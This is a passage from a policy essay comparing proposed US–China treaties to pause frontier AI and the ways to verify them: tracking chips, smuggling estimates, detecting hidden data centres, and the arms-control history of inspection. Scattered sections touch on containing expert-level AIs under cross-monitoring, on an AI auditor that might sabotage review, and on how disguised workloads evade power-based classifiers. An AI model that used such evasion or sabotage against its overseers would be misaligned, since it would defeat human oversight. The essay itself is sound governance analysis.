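Others could complain that the draft is too lenient. It leaves existing chips in place, so a country that abandoned the agreement might build superintelligence before others could stop it. Scher and colleagues accept this risk to preserve the use of current AI. They say a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if the chips and the factories that make them were dismantled.

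They also recognise that governments are not ready for such an agreement, so they propose introducing it in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and adding more burdensome restrictions as political support grows. *A Tentative Draft* advises governments against smaller first steps, arguing that the situation is already out of hand. The timing matters because the limits on training assume that nobody has yet built a dangerous model. If a model could cause a catastrophe merely by being run, or could automate much of AI research, the agreement would have to control inference too, which Scher and colleagues expect to require more invasive measures. A slow start might be the only one that is politically possible, but it might also come too late for the treaty as written to work.

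### Plan A and the rising ceiling

The AI Futures Project describes Plan A as a recommendation and estimates in *AI 2040* that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the plan. The group believes people can slow the arrival of superintelligence but not prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The scenario assumes that the American government is unusually wise and that other countries follow their own interests, even when that means working against the United States.

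In the timetable Gan summarises, the two powers make a deal in 2029 and pause frontier development at the level of top human experts from 2035 to 2040. They declare their compute, count each other's chips and allow training only in data centres that both can audit. Each state regulates its own companies and can see what the other's companies are doing.

Until the pause, the parties raise their shared ceiling on capabilities mainly by using more compute. They try to slow algorithmic progress, and companies have to publish any new algorithms they discover. A joint body called the Consortium decides which algorithms are too dangerous to use. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the main attraction of relying on compute is that a very large model can be powerful while still reasoning in written steps that people can read. A smaller model might need more efficient methods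 to reach the same level, such as reasoning in "neuralese", strings of internal numbers that mean nothing to a human reader.

During the pause, the two countries would use huge numbers of expert-level AIs to work on safety, medicine and other problems. *Introducing Plan A* justifies this on the grounds that the AIs could be contained. The data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying a model's weights over them would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch each system and report suspicious behaviour to people. These precautions would not contain a superintelligence, so the parties would stop before building one.

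Unlike MIRI's draft, Plan A also requires promises about the economy. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview about the scenario, write that the economy would still roughly double every year. Small differences in growth would then upset the balance between the two powers. *Introducing Plan A* gives the example of an American economy growing by 150 per cent a year and a Chinese one by 100 per cent. If they started at the same size, the American economy would be nine times as large after ten years. The parties would therefore confine AI-driven industry to special zones that they could all monitor.

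If it worked, Plan A would give up far less than a decades-long halt. But governments would have to supervise a much larger and faster-changing industry. Friedman objects that inspection goes from immature prototypes to near-total accounting of the world's compute in about three years in the scenario. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to develop. Even if that is right, the two governments would have to install the equipment in every large data centre and agree on how to interpret its readings.

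### Dry tinder

Forethought's essay warns that Plan A could hold off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, while creating the conditions for a later one. The parties would keep accumulating compute while they held software back, and that compute could fuel an explosion.

In the scenario, the world's stock of compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and about 100-fold again by 2040. Forethought cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, an explosion would run 25 times as fast as it would have in 2030. By 2040 it would run about 600 times as fast, so an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 could take less than a day.

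The exact speed depends heavily on that estimate, but the danger remains under a more cautious one. In Gan's model, tenfold more compute makes research only about three times as fast. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase would still compress a year of research into less than four days. No government could hold a debate, consult its allies and prepare a response in that time.

Algorithms would also accumulate. The Consortium might forbid developers to use a newly published method, but anyone could read how it worked. A country that broke the agreement could use all the forbidden methods at once. More countries and companies would also acquire enough compute to start an intelligence explosion. Each would have reason to fear the others and might be tempted to act first.

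Whether this makes Plan A worse than doing nothing depends on what would happen without it. Forethought argues that if uncontrolled AI were almost certain to kill everyone anyway, a faster explosion would add little to the danger. But if the risk were 10 per cent, because a shortage of compute would have kept AI from improving itself very quickly, Plan A would remove that shortage and might cause the explosion it was meant to prevent.

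The AI Futures Project knows about the problem and relies on a threat to destroy a violator's data centres. Forethought doubts that either government would carry out this threat. Gan's response window would shrink more slowly during Plan A's pause, because compute would at most double each year from 2034, whereas it quadruples each year in Gan's model. But compute in Plan A grows fivefold a year at first, and by 2034 the stock would already be several hundred times as large as in 2030.

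MIRI's draft has a milder version of the same weakness. It tracks newly made chips but doesn't stop their production, so if the treaty collapsed after 20 years, both countries could have far more compute than they have now. They would have fewer unused algorithms if the research ban had held.

Forethought proposes instead that the parties ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. This would keep the stock of compute small, but software leaks more easily than hardware, and a hidden project could use whatever leaked. To reduce this risk, Forethought suggests better security and favouring algorithms that work only at large scale. Forethought is undecided about which method is safer overall, but would start with software because the parties could add chips later, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy valuable data centres they had already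 built.

A reader of Forethought's essay replied that software is less predictable and much harder to govern than hardware. Someone might discover a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples, and the two governments would then have to argue about which research was acceptable. The parties would have to choose between a restraint that is easier to check and one that is less dangerous if it fails.

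### Open research without an agreed judge

Publishing all research fits Plan A's aim of preventing secret advances, but it does not prevent public ones. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement expected researchers to find and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied that this was overstated, since the plan includes serious attempts to slow algorithmic progress and about 90 per cent of that progress depends on large amounts of compute. Nobody in the exchange gave evidence for that figure.

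The rate of algorithmic progress matters because *Introducing Plan A* says inspectors might miss 1.5 per cent of existing chips. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year and a hidden project could use all the improvements, after four years those chips would be as productive as the world's entire stock had been at the start. *Introducing Plan A* predicts that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That is plausible only if the parties succeed in slowing algorithmic progress or if most improvements are useless to a small project. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's researchers report that they had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

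A respondent quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* doubts that the pause is possible, arguing that if millions of AIs as capable as the best human experts worked for years, they would produce superintelligence long before 2040. The parties could forbid those AIs from working on better AI and monitor what they did. But safety research requires understanding how AI systems learn, and some of the same findings would help someone build a stronger system. The Consortium would have to decide repeatedly which results were safe to use.

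The main complaint in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* is that the plan has no procedure for joint decisions. That gap is most damaging here, because disputes would arise whenever someone proposed to raise the ceiling, permit an algorithm or end the pause. A halt requires fewer decisions because the default answer is no, and *A Tentative Draft* also specifies how to make them. In an emergency, the head of the agency could change the limits on training, clusters or research immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

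Written procedures would let each government see, before it signed, how much control it was giving up. The two powers could still disagree, and either could leave if it lost an important vote. Plan A leaves out these procedures, so neither Washington nor Beijing could tell from the scenario what it had promised to accept.

A member of the AI Futures Project wrote in the discussion of the announcement that a much longer halt, which the scenario calls Plan S, was a serious proposal and might even be better than the project's own plan. The two camps agree that the United States and China should keep each other from racing. They disagree about how long a treaty could last and whether the years it gained would be more useful with powerful AI or without it.

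### An earlier cap and a treaty with a trigger

The idea of a ban based on compute is older than either proposal. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and a co-author, proposed a worldwide ban on developing AI systems above a set amount of compute. The announcement invited others to strengthen the treaty and specify its limits in more detail. MIRI's draft is much stricter and more detailed, with separate limits for post-training and clusters and a ban on some research.

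Under the conditional treaty in the South China Morning Post article, the parties would promise less at the outset, because the limits would apply only once a model came close to posing a global threat. Such a treaty could appeal to governments that disagree about how soon superintelligence will arrive, since a government that thought the danger was far off would expect to give up nothing for years.

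The trigger is hard to choose. Scher and colleagues argue that no method reliably predicts when a system will develop dangerous abilities. A safety institute can test a model only after a company has trained it, and by then somebody could steal it or run it in secret. To be safe, the institutes would have to set the trigger well below the dangerous level. The treaty would then take effect early, resemble an ordinary cap, and lose much of its appeal to governments that did not want a cap.

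The country whose model was under suspicion would also have the strongest reason to dispute the result. The two countries' regulators might disagree, as they do in Plan A's 2031 episode, and the existence of a conditional treaty would depend on their judgement. The first such judgement might come when one country was about to gain a large advantage.

### Which duties fall equally

Both detailed designs apply the same written rules to the United States and China. They differ most in how they affect the current inequality between the two countries.

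| Duty | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Limit capabilities | Same limits on training, but each side keeps its existing models | Same ceiling, which both sides reach |
| Declare chips | Same rule, with no requirement for equal stocks | Same rule, with stocks becoming much closer |
| Control research | Same ban on both sides | Same duty to publish, which costs the side with better methods more |
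| Accept inspection | Same rule, with more American sites to inspect | Same rule, with more political change required in China |

MIRI's draft would give the United States and China formally equal duties but preserve much of the inequality that existed when they signed. The United States would lose the chance to extend its lead, and China would lose the chance to close the gap by its own efforts. A training run of at most 10²⁴ FLOP could not easily reproduce the best existing American models, and the draft would also forbid the research that might make this possible. Unless China bought, copied or stole those models, it could remain six to eight months behind for as long as the halt lasted. It would also have about a fifth as many chips as the United States to run its models on.

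A conditional treaty could favour either side, depending on which countries have to stop when a model is found dangerous. If only the country that built the model had to stop, the leader would probably have to stop first, and the follower could continue until it reached the same level. If both countries had to stop, the follower would remain behind. Negotiators could therefore agree on the same test for every model and still disagree about who must stop when one fails.

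Plan A comes much closer to equality of outcome. Forethought puts the shares of compute before the deal at 80 per cent for the United States, 8 per cent for China and 12 per cent for everyone else. By 2040 in the scenario, the United States has 35 per cent, China 20 per cent and other countries 45 per cent. The ratio of American to Chinese compute falls from 10:1 to 7:4, close to the naval treaty's 5:3. China would also learn American companies' methods, because everyone would have to publish.

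These terms would give Beijing a good reason to accept inspection, but they would also give Washington a good reason to refuse. Forethought worries that if the deal collapsed and a race followed, China would be in a much stronger position to win than it is now, and might use its victory to establish a worldwide dictatorship. Forethought still considers this objection far from decisive, because it expects Plan A to reduce the risk of losing control of AI by more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance. It would prefer a version that better preserved the present balance, but that would remove part of what China was supposed to gain.

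In the Plan A scenario, each country would keep a reserve of chips in proportion to what it owned before the deal, safe from the threat to destroy data centres. If both sides lost all their other chips, the United States would again have ten times as much compute as China. The two countries would therefore have equal compute only as long as both kept their promises.

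## Finding hidden chips and hidden research

The limits in MIRI's draft and Plan A would restrain only the chips that inspectors know about. Each government would therefore want an account of the world's AI chips complete enough to rule out a large hidden stock. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides this work into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding the chips that already exist. It sorts the measures in eight published proposals by task and concludes that finding existing chips would be the first task to become impossible if the compute needed for a violation kept falling. Inspectors can watch a known chip equally well in a large cluster or a small one, but a smaller hidden site leaves fewer traces.

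Inspectors would have to combine several kinds of evidence, because each has gaps.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Production records | New chips leaving the few advanced factories | Chips sold before tracking began or stolen on the way |
| Sales registers | The first owner of most chips | Chips that the buyer resold, leased or bought under false pretences |
| Declarations | Sites that their owners admit to | Anything an owner hides |
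| Satellite images | Undisguised sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more | Smaller or underground sites |
| Power records | Large, constant loads on the grid | Sites with their own generators |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Projects that many people know about | Small, loyal teams |
| Challenge inspections | Whether a suspected site is in breach | Sites that nobody suspects |

### Tracking new chips

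New chips are the easiest to count because so few companies can make them. TSMC fabricates almost all leading AI chips and dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that inspectors follow each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored data centre. Governments would normally refuse transfers to anywhere else, and any factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop production.

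*Introducing Plan A* presents a similar system as a tightening of existing export controls. Washington and Beijing would tell chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and manufacturers such as TSMC, Intel and China's SMIC, to supply only licensed customers. Each government would send auditors to check the other's companies.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider secret factories for frontier chips infeasible for the next few years because such plants are so large and complex. If a treaty had to cover simpler chips, a secret factory would become more practical, but it would still be easier to find than the data centre it supplied. They judge that tracking could work today, but they examine only the technology, not whether Beijing would let American auditors into SMIC or how either government would confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

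### Chips sold before the treaty

Tracking chips at the factory would not cover those already sold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, based on company accounts, analysts' reports and the press. Koopmanschap and Barten use a later Epoch AI total of 20.2 million, apparently in the same unit. Epoch AI could identify the companies that owned 15.7 million of these. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would identify many of these owners and leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

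Knowing who owns a chip does not show where it is. Epoch AI has also used permits, company documents and satellite images to catalogue large data centres, but the sites it has identified hold only 15 per cent of the world's chips. A treaty could close much of this gap by requiring owners to declare their sites. Five American companies own most of the compute that Epoch AI counts, so their asset records alone would account for much of the total.

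Rodriguez and Cox report Plan A's estimate that about 99 per cent of AI compute sits in large data centres that owners could declare. The remaining 1 per cent of 20.2 million H100-equivalents is about 200,000, enough for 20 sites of 10,000 each. Plan A would trace chips outside the giant data centres mainly through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, but those records are least reliable for chips that someone has tried to hide.

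### Smuggled chips

Recent prosecutions show how customer records can fail to reveal where hardware ends up. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), prosecutors accuse the owner of a Californian company of sending restricted servers to China with papers that named users in Malaysia and Singapore. The packing list for one order of 27 servers, worth about $7.6 million, gave Kuala Lumpur as the destination, but an alleged accomplice soon told a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone on to China.

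In a larger case, prosecutors say that people linked to the server maker Super Micro sold about $2.5 billion worth of servers to a Bangkok company that was a front for buyers in China. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports that the accused deceived compliance officers with dummy servers carrying genuine Nvidia labels. American officials say Nvidia should have noticed that the Bangkok company lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre space the servers would need. Nvidia replied that a young company's growth plan is not a warning sign. A treaty body could routinely compare buyers' chip purchases with their electricity supply, since a buyer with far more chips than it can power has probably sent some of them elsewhere.

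Lawful sales can also leave a register out of date. American companies with Chinese owners have bought advanced chips and later leased or sold some to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). ChinaTalk argues that the American government needs "know your customer" records, in which suppliers identify who is actually using their chips, to understand how China uses compute and gets around controls. For a treaty, these records would have to cover every resale and lease as well as the first sale.

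Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) explains why estimates of chip smuggling are so wide. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted or missing by the end of 2025. Epoch AI had to guess what share of all smuggling these cases represent. It used a range of 10 to 80 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The total would be 375,000 if investigators had found 80 per cent of it and 3 million if they had found 10 per cent, before any discount for false allegations.

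As a check, Epoch AI multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by the amount each was likely to sell. This gave a median of 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the diversion cases. Epoch AI combined the two into its estimate of 660,000. ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000. Both organisations built on the same 2024 study by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

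Chips smuggled into China are hidden from the United States but not necessarily from the Chinese government, since selling them is legal there. China could order its companies to declare these chips when a treaty began, which would be easier if the United States promised not to punish the buyers. But if China declared 400,000 chips, the United States could not tell whether that was all of them or a quarter.

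### Searching for a hidden site

Satellites can observe a country without its permission, and the clearest sign of a data centre in their images is cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and fits into a building of 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building stands out. Smaller sites are harder to identify, because the cooling equipment for 1,000 H100-equivalents resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit into a 12-metre container.

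Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a computer program examining satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. This cutoff depends on power, but a treaty would measure computing speed. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), chips' computing performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold each year. If that continued for three years, a 10-megawatt site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents now could hold about 41,000.

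Electricity records help only if the local utility cooperates. A constant load of 10 megawatts is easy to see but could belong to a factory, a university or a cryptocurrency mine. The United States alone has 137 known mining sites, some drawing up to 500 megawatts. A government could also generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, while the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply electricity in the low hundreds of megawatts.

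Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but a state can close its airspace to them. Ground sensors can pick up vibrations from an underground site, but someone must first suspect the site and put sensors nearby. Inspectors looking for a well-hidden project would probably depend more on people than on instruments.

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026), who also led the work on MIRI's draft, proposes secure channels and rewards for whistleblowers. The model is the American financial regulator's programme, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Informants and their families could also be offered asylum. Even with the same right to report in both countries, informants would probably reveal more about the United States than about China, where the courts and the press would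 give them less protection.

A tip or a strange image would have to lead to a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a place that one party suspects. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to demand one at any facility in any member state, and the host may not refuse. No member has ever used this right. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve search warrants. This might reassure a government that feared spying, but it would also give a violator time to argue.

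Koopmanschap and Barten judge that inspectors could find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody deliberately concealed them. They cannot rule out that concealment could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000, although they consider the upper end difficult to hide. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

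### What a small site could do

Whether a missed site matters depends on how quickly it could break the rules. Suppose each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is 40 per cent of its peak 16-bit speed. Then

training time in seconds = FLOP / (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴)

Sixteen chips perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They need about 1.56 × 10⁸ seconds, or five years, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, MIRI's ceiling for a training run. A thousand chips need 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or 29 days.

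| Hidden chips | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for an equally capable model after three years of better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | About 16 kilowatts | 5 years | 67 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 9.5 months | 11 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 29 days | 26 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 3 days | 2.6 hours |

The last column assumes that the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year and that the hidden project can use every improvement.

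A site with 1,000 chips is too small for satellites to identify reliably, but it could reach MIRI's ceiling within a month. To enforce a limit this low, inspectors would need nearly complete records of the chips themselves, because they could not rely on finding buildings. A looser limit is easier to police but would permit much more capable models. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP. Training at that threshold would take 79 years with 1,000 chips, or nine and a half months with 100,000.

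### Adding up weak signals

Inspectors could tolerate unreliable methods if several of them might expose the same site. Suppose five independent methods each have a 30 per cent chance of finding it in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ ≈ 0.83

or 83 per cent. After two years it would be 97 per cent.

In practice, methods for detecting hidden sites do not fail independently. An underground site with its own generator escapes both satellites and electricity records, and a small, carefully chosen staff makes spying, interviews and whistleblowing less likely to reveal it. The builder also knows which methods inspectors use and can plan against all of them.

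Suppose half of all hidden projects are careless and half are careful, and each method has a 55 per cent chance of finding a careless project in a year but only a 5 per cent chance of finding a careful one. The average is still 30 per cent, but five methods would now find 98 per cent of the careless projects and 23 per cent of the careful ones in a year, or about 60 per cent overall. After two years the total would reach 70 per cent, compared with 97 per cent if every project had the same 30 per cent chance of being found by each method in a year. A determined government would presumably run a careful project. In Gan's terms, the methods would produce about 0.021 findings a month against such a project, while deterrence requires 0.032 even on the first day of a pause.

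Combining methods still helps. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a site may look ordinary from above but draw unusual amounts of power, so using overhead images and power data together narrows the search more than using either alone. It also reduces false alarms, which could otherwise overwhelm inspectors. Between about 1,300 and 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than one megawatt. Wrongly flagging 2 per cent of them would produce 27 to 600 suspects, and every challenge inspection of an innocent site would use up some goodwill.

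### Research that needs few chips

Even a complete chip register would not show whether researchers had learned to do more with the same chips. Scher cites a 2025 study by Barnett of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to produce about half of those innovations. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small, and MIRI's draft would leave clusters up to twice that size undeclared.

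Developers report that many ideas that work well in small tests fail in large models, and some of the most important innovations are useful mainly at large scale. A hidden team with eight chips might therefore collect promising ideas without knowing which mattered. To find out, it would need more compute, which would make it easier to detect.

Few people have the skills to advance the frontier, so it is also feasible to monitor them for now. If governments made the work a crime, Scher expects total research effort to fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls this estimate speculative. This advantage would disappear if AI systems learned to do the research, because a hidden project could run copies of a model instead of employing researchers. It would then have few potential whistleblowers and would need to hide only its chips.

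### Checking limits on research

Scher lists 28 mechanisms for verifying limits on research, though five are mainly preventive or supporting measures. Governments could introduce several of them quickly, including whistleblower channels, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements from employees that no forbidden research is under way. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence to be the most effective against covert projects. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a precedent for interviews, since it lets inspectors question a facility's staff. Signed statements are cheap but would not stop a capable violator. Polygraphs are too unreliable to do more than suggest whom to investigate further.

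At organisations that declare their work, an AI system could screen all code, experiment logs and research documents and report only signs of a violation, so inspectors would see few trade secrets. They would still need proof that the system had screened everything, that nobody had tricked it, and that it was not sabotaging the review. Full-time auditors could work alongside it, much as American nuclear regulators have kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978.

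Reviewing the training code at monitored data centres could also expose research done elsewhere. A covert team might test its ideas on a few hidden chips and then want to train a full model on a large declared cluster. Inspectors who found an unfamiliar method in the code could ask where it came from. Reviews of training data are further from ready, because the proposed ways to prove which data went into a model need more work and the parties would also have to define what counts as a forbidden improvement in data.

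None of these reviews would catch a team that did its research and trained its model in the same secret data centre. Scher considers such sites the hardest problem in verifying research limits. He also warns that governments could misuse employee monitoring and searches to suppress political opponents or legitimate science. Whistleblower channels are much less open to this misuse, which is another reason to start with them.

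### How large a covert project could be

Published estimates suggest that a government could hide tens of thousands of chips, and perhaps a few hundred thousand. In a passage quoted by a commenter on *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, the AI Futures Project estimates that a Chinese effort that began diverting chips a year before the deal could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That would be about 20,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents out of the present stock of 20.2 million. The project's own median is 1.5 million, because it expects the world's stock to be much larger by then, and a team member notes that this figure does not yet allow for the chance of detection.

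Koopmanschap and Barten consider about a million chips unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on how many could be hidden today. A single hidden site holding all of them is very unlikely, because it would need about a gigawatt of power and many of the chips probably sit in small, ordinary businesses.

The danger of a hidden stock of chips depends on how much a shortage of compute slows research. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in compute makes rapid AI-driven progress six times slower, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8. Gan's model implies a factor of only about three. The table applies both estimates to a hidden project competing with a developer that owns five million H100-equivalents, roughly Google's holdings. It also extends the AI Futures Project's estimate to larger and smaller cuts.

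| Hidden H100-equivalents | Years to make one year of the large developer's progress, AI Futures Project | The same, Gan |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 126 | 22 |
| 100,000 | 21 | 7 |
| 300,000 | 9 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

On either assumption, a project with 100,000 chips or fewer would gain a lead only slowly, but one with 300,000 could be dangerous within a treaty's lifetime, particularly if a few months of progress were enough for a decisive advantage. These figures leave out methods the project copied from others, which would shorten the times considerably. They also depend on AI research continuing to need large amounts of compute.

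It is harder to say how long a project could stay hidden, because nobody has published measured detection rates. At the rates assumed for a careful project in the earlier example, half of such projects would remain undiscovered after 2.7 years. The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, gives some idea of the pace in practice. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by late 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. The US Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and inspected the company in June 2025 with help from Singapore's authorities. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the case had become a criminal investigation by November 2026, but prosecutors had announced no charges.

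That investigation has taken more than two years in a friendly country, and the missing processors may still have an innocent explanation. A military project inside China or the United States could plausibly stay hidden for at least as long if it used only tens of thousands of chips. The AI Futures Project lists reliable lie detectors and AI auditors that protect secrets among its research priorities, hoping that both would shorten the search. Until such tools exist, a treaty could tolerate a hidden project of this size only if better algorithms did not make its chips much more productive.

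## Checking how chips are used without exposing secrets

After a government declares a data centre, inspectors still have to find out what its chips are doing. The best evidence, such as training code, data and model weights, is also what a developer most wants to keep from its rivals. Weapons inspectors have long faced a similar problem.

### Why states refuse inspection

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals spend heavily on weapons to reach a balance of power that they could have negotiated more cheaply. They consider the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, incomplete because a state can prove its compliance by giving inspectors enough access. In their view, a full explanation must also show why states refuse that access.

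Their answer is that inspectors learn more than they came to check. A visit to confirm that a military base holds no banned missiles also shows the visitors how to attack the base. Inspection must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. In their model, τ is the chance that monitoring detects a violation in a given period. An agreement that relies on inspectors is possible only if

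τ needed to deter cheating ≤ highest τ that is safe for the inspected state

The left side rises if a cheater could arm quickly or gain a large advantage, and the right side falls if inspection exposes a lot of militarily useful information. If spies and satellites alone can deter cheating, the states need no inspectors and the conflict does not arise. The basic model lets only one state arm, but Coe and Vaynman extend it to two in an online appendix and find that the main results still hold.

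In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement would always be possible if inspection revealed only whether each side was complying, even if cheating could quickly bring a decisive advantage. Perfect inspection would reveal the cheating at once, and the victim could respond just as it would have without an agreement. Gan's model of an AI pause gives less reason for hope, partly because it assumes monitoring is costly, while theirs treats the cost as negligible. A pause might also leave the victim slower to respond, since it would have to restart its own development.

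### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Iraq suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites of the Special Security Office. That office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and guarding Saddam. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and had reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

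The Washington Naval Treaty needed no inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the shipyard. The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers, so checking compliance would have required inspections. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

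The talks that led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 show how negotiators can ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories on those terms. It later proposed giving inspectors access to only one production facility. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type, without revealing technical details of permitted missiles.

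According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure doesn't show how much of this arming better inspection could have prevented. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics, and Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before its enforceability matters. The theory explains well why governments limited battleships and not aircraft, but it is harder to show that they would have limited aircraft if inspections could have been done without exposing Britain's secrets.

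### What a data centre has to hide

AI chips, like the aircraft of the 1930s and unlike battleships, have both civilian and military uses. The same chip can be used to run a chatbot, train a frontier model or plan a military operation. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, that a state can observe its rival's investment in chips and power from outside but cannot reliably learn the details of the rival's computations that way. A treaty on how chips are used therefore needs the inspected state's cooperation.

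That cooperation risks exposing secrets. Inspectors can count missiles without learning how the engines work, but an inspector who reads training code to check whether a method is allowed learns the method, and one who copies the weights has the whole model. Some data centres also do military or intelligence work, and a list of their locations could help an enemy choose targets.

A treaty could exempt military sites from inspection. Coe and Vaynman cite the nuclear agreement with Iran, which provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. In an AI treaty, the same exemption would give each side an obvious place to carry out forbidden training. Harack and colleagues suggest a precaution with a smaller drawback, building AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment so that inspectors see less of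 it.

### How much work inspectors must account for

Baker and colleagues divide the check on a known data centre into two parts. Inspectors must confirm that the operator did the work it declared and that this work followed the rules. They must also confirm that the chips did nothing else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a method called compute accounting for the second part. The operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, inspectors test the register, and any chip-hours they cannot explain must be too few to carry out a violation.

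The share of a site's computing that can go unaccounted for depends on the size of the site and the treaty's limit. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 of them can perform about 10²⁵ in 30 days. To rule out a secret training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft, inspectors would have to account for just over 90 per cent of that work. At a site with a million chips, they would have to account for more than 99.9 per cent, or 99.99 per cent to enforce the draft's lower limit on post-training. If a violator spread the run over a year, the share that could go unaccounted for would be 12 times smaller still. Low limits are therefore very difficult to check in the largest data centres.

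To meet such standards, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. One uses security features in the chips, two use separate devices that record network traffic or physical signals such as power use, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer, if complete, could in principle verify compliance on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat them all.

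### Telling training from inference

Training and inference draw electricity in different patterns, so a meter outside the chip can help an inspector tell them apart without seeing code, data or weights. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that classifiers using power and other measurements have identified training with 95 per cent accuracy where operators cooperated. It also reports that nobody had systematically tested these classifiers against operators who deliberately disguise their workloads.

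Researchers have since begun to do so. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes two other 2026 studies in which classifiers recognised training with 97 and 98 per cent accuracy. In one, detection fell to 43 per cent against a disguised form of low-rank adaptation, a fine-tuning method that needs relatively little computing power. In the other, it fell to between 48 and 88 per cent, although an additional test raised it to at least 98 per cent. These classifiers learn from examples of training, so an operator can look for a disguise that the examples did not include.

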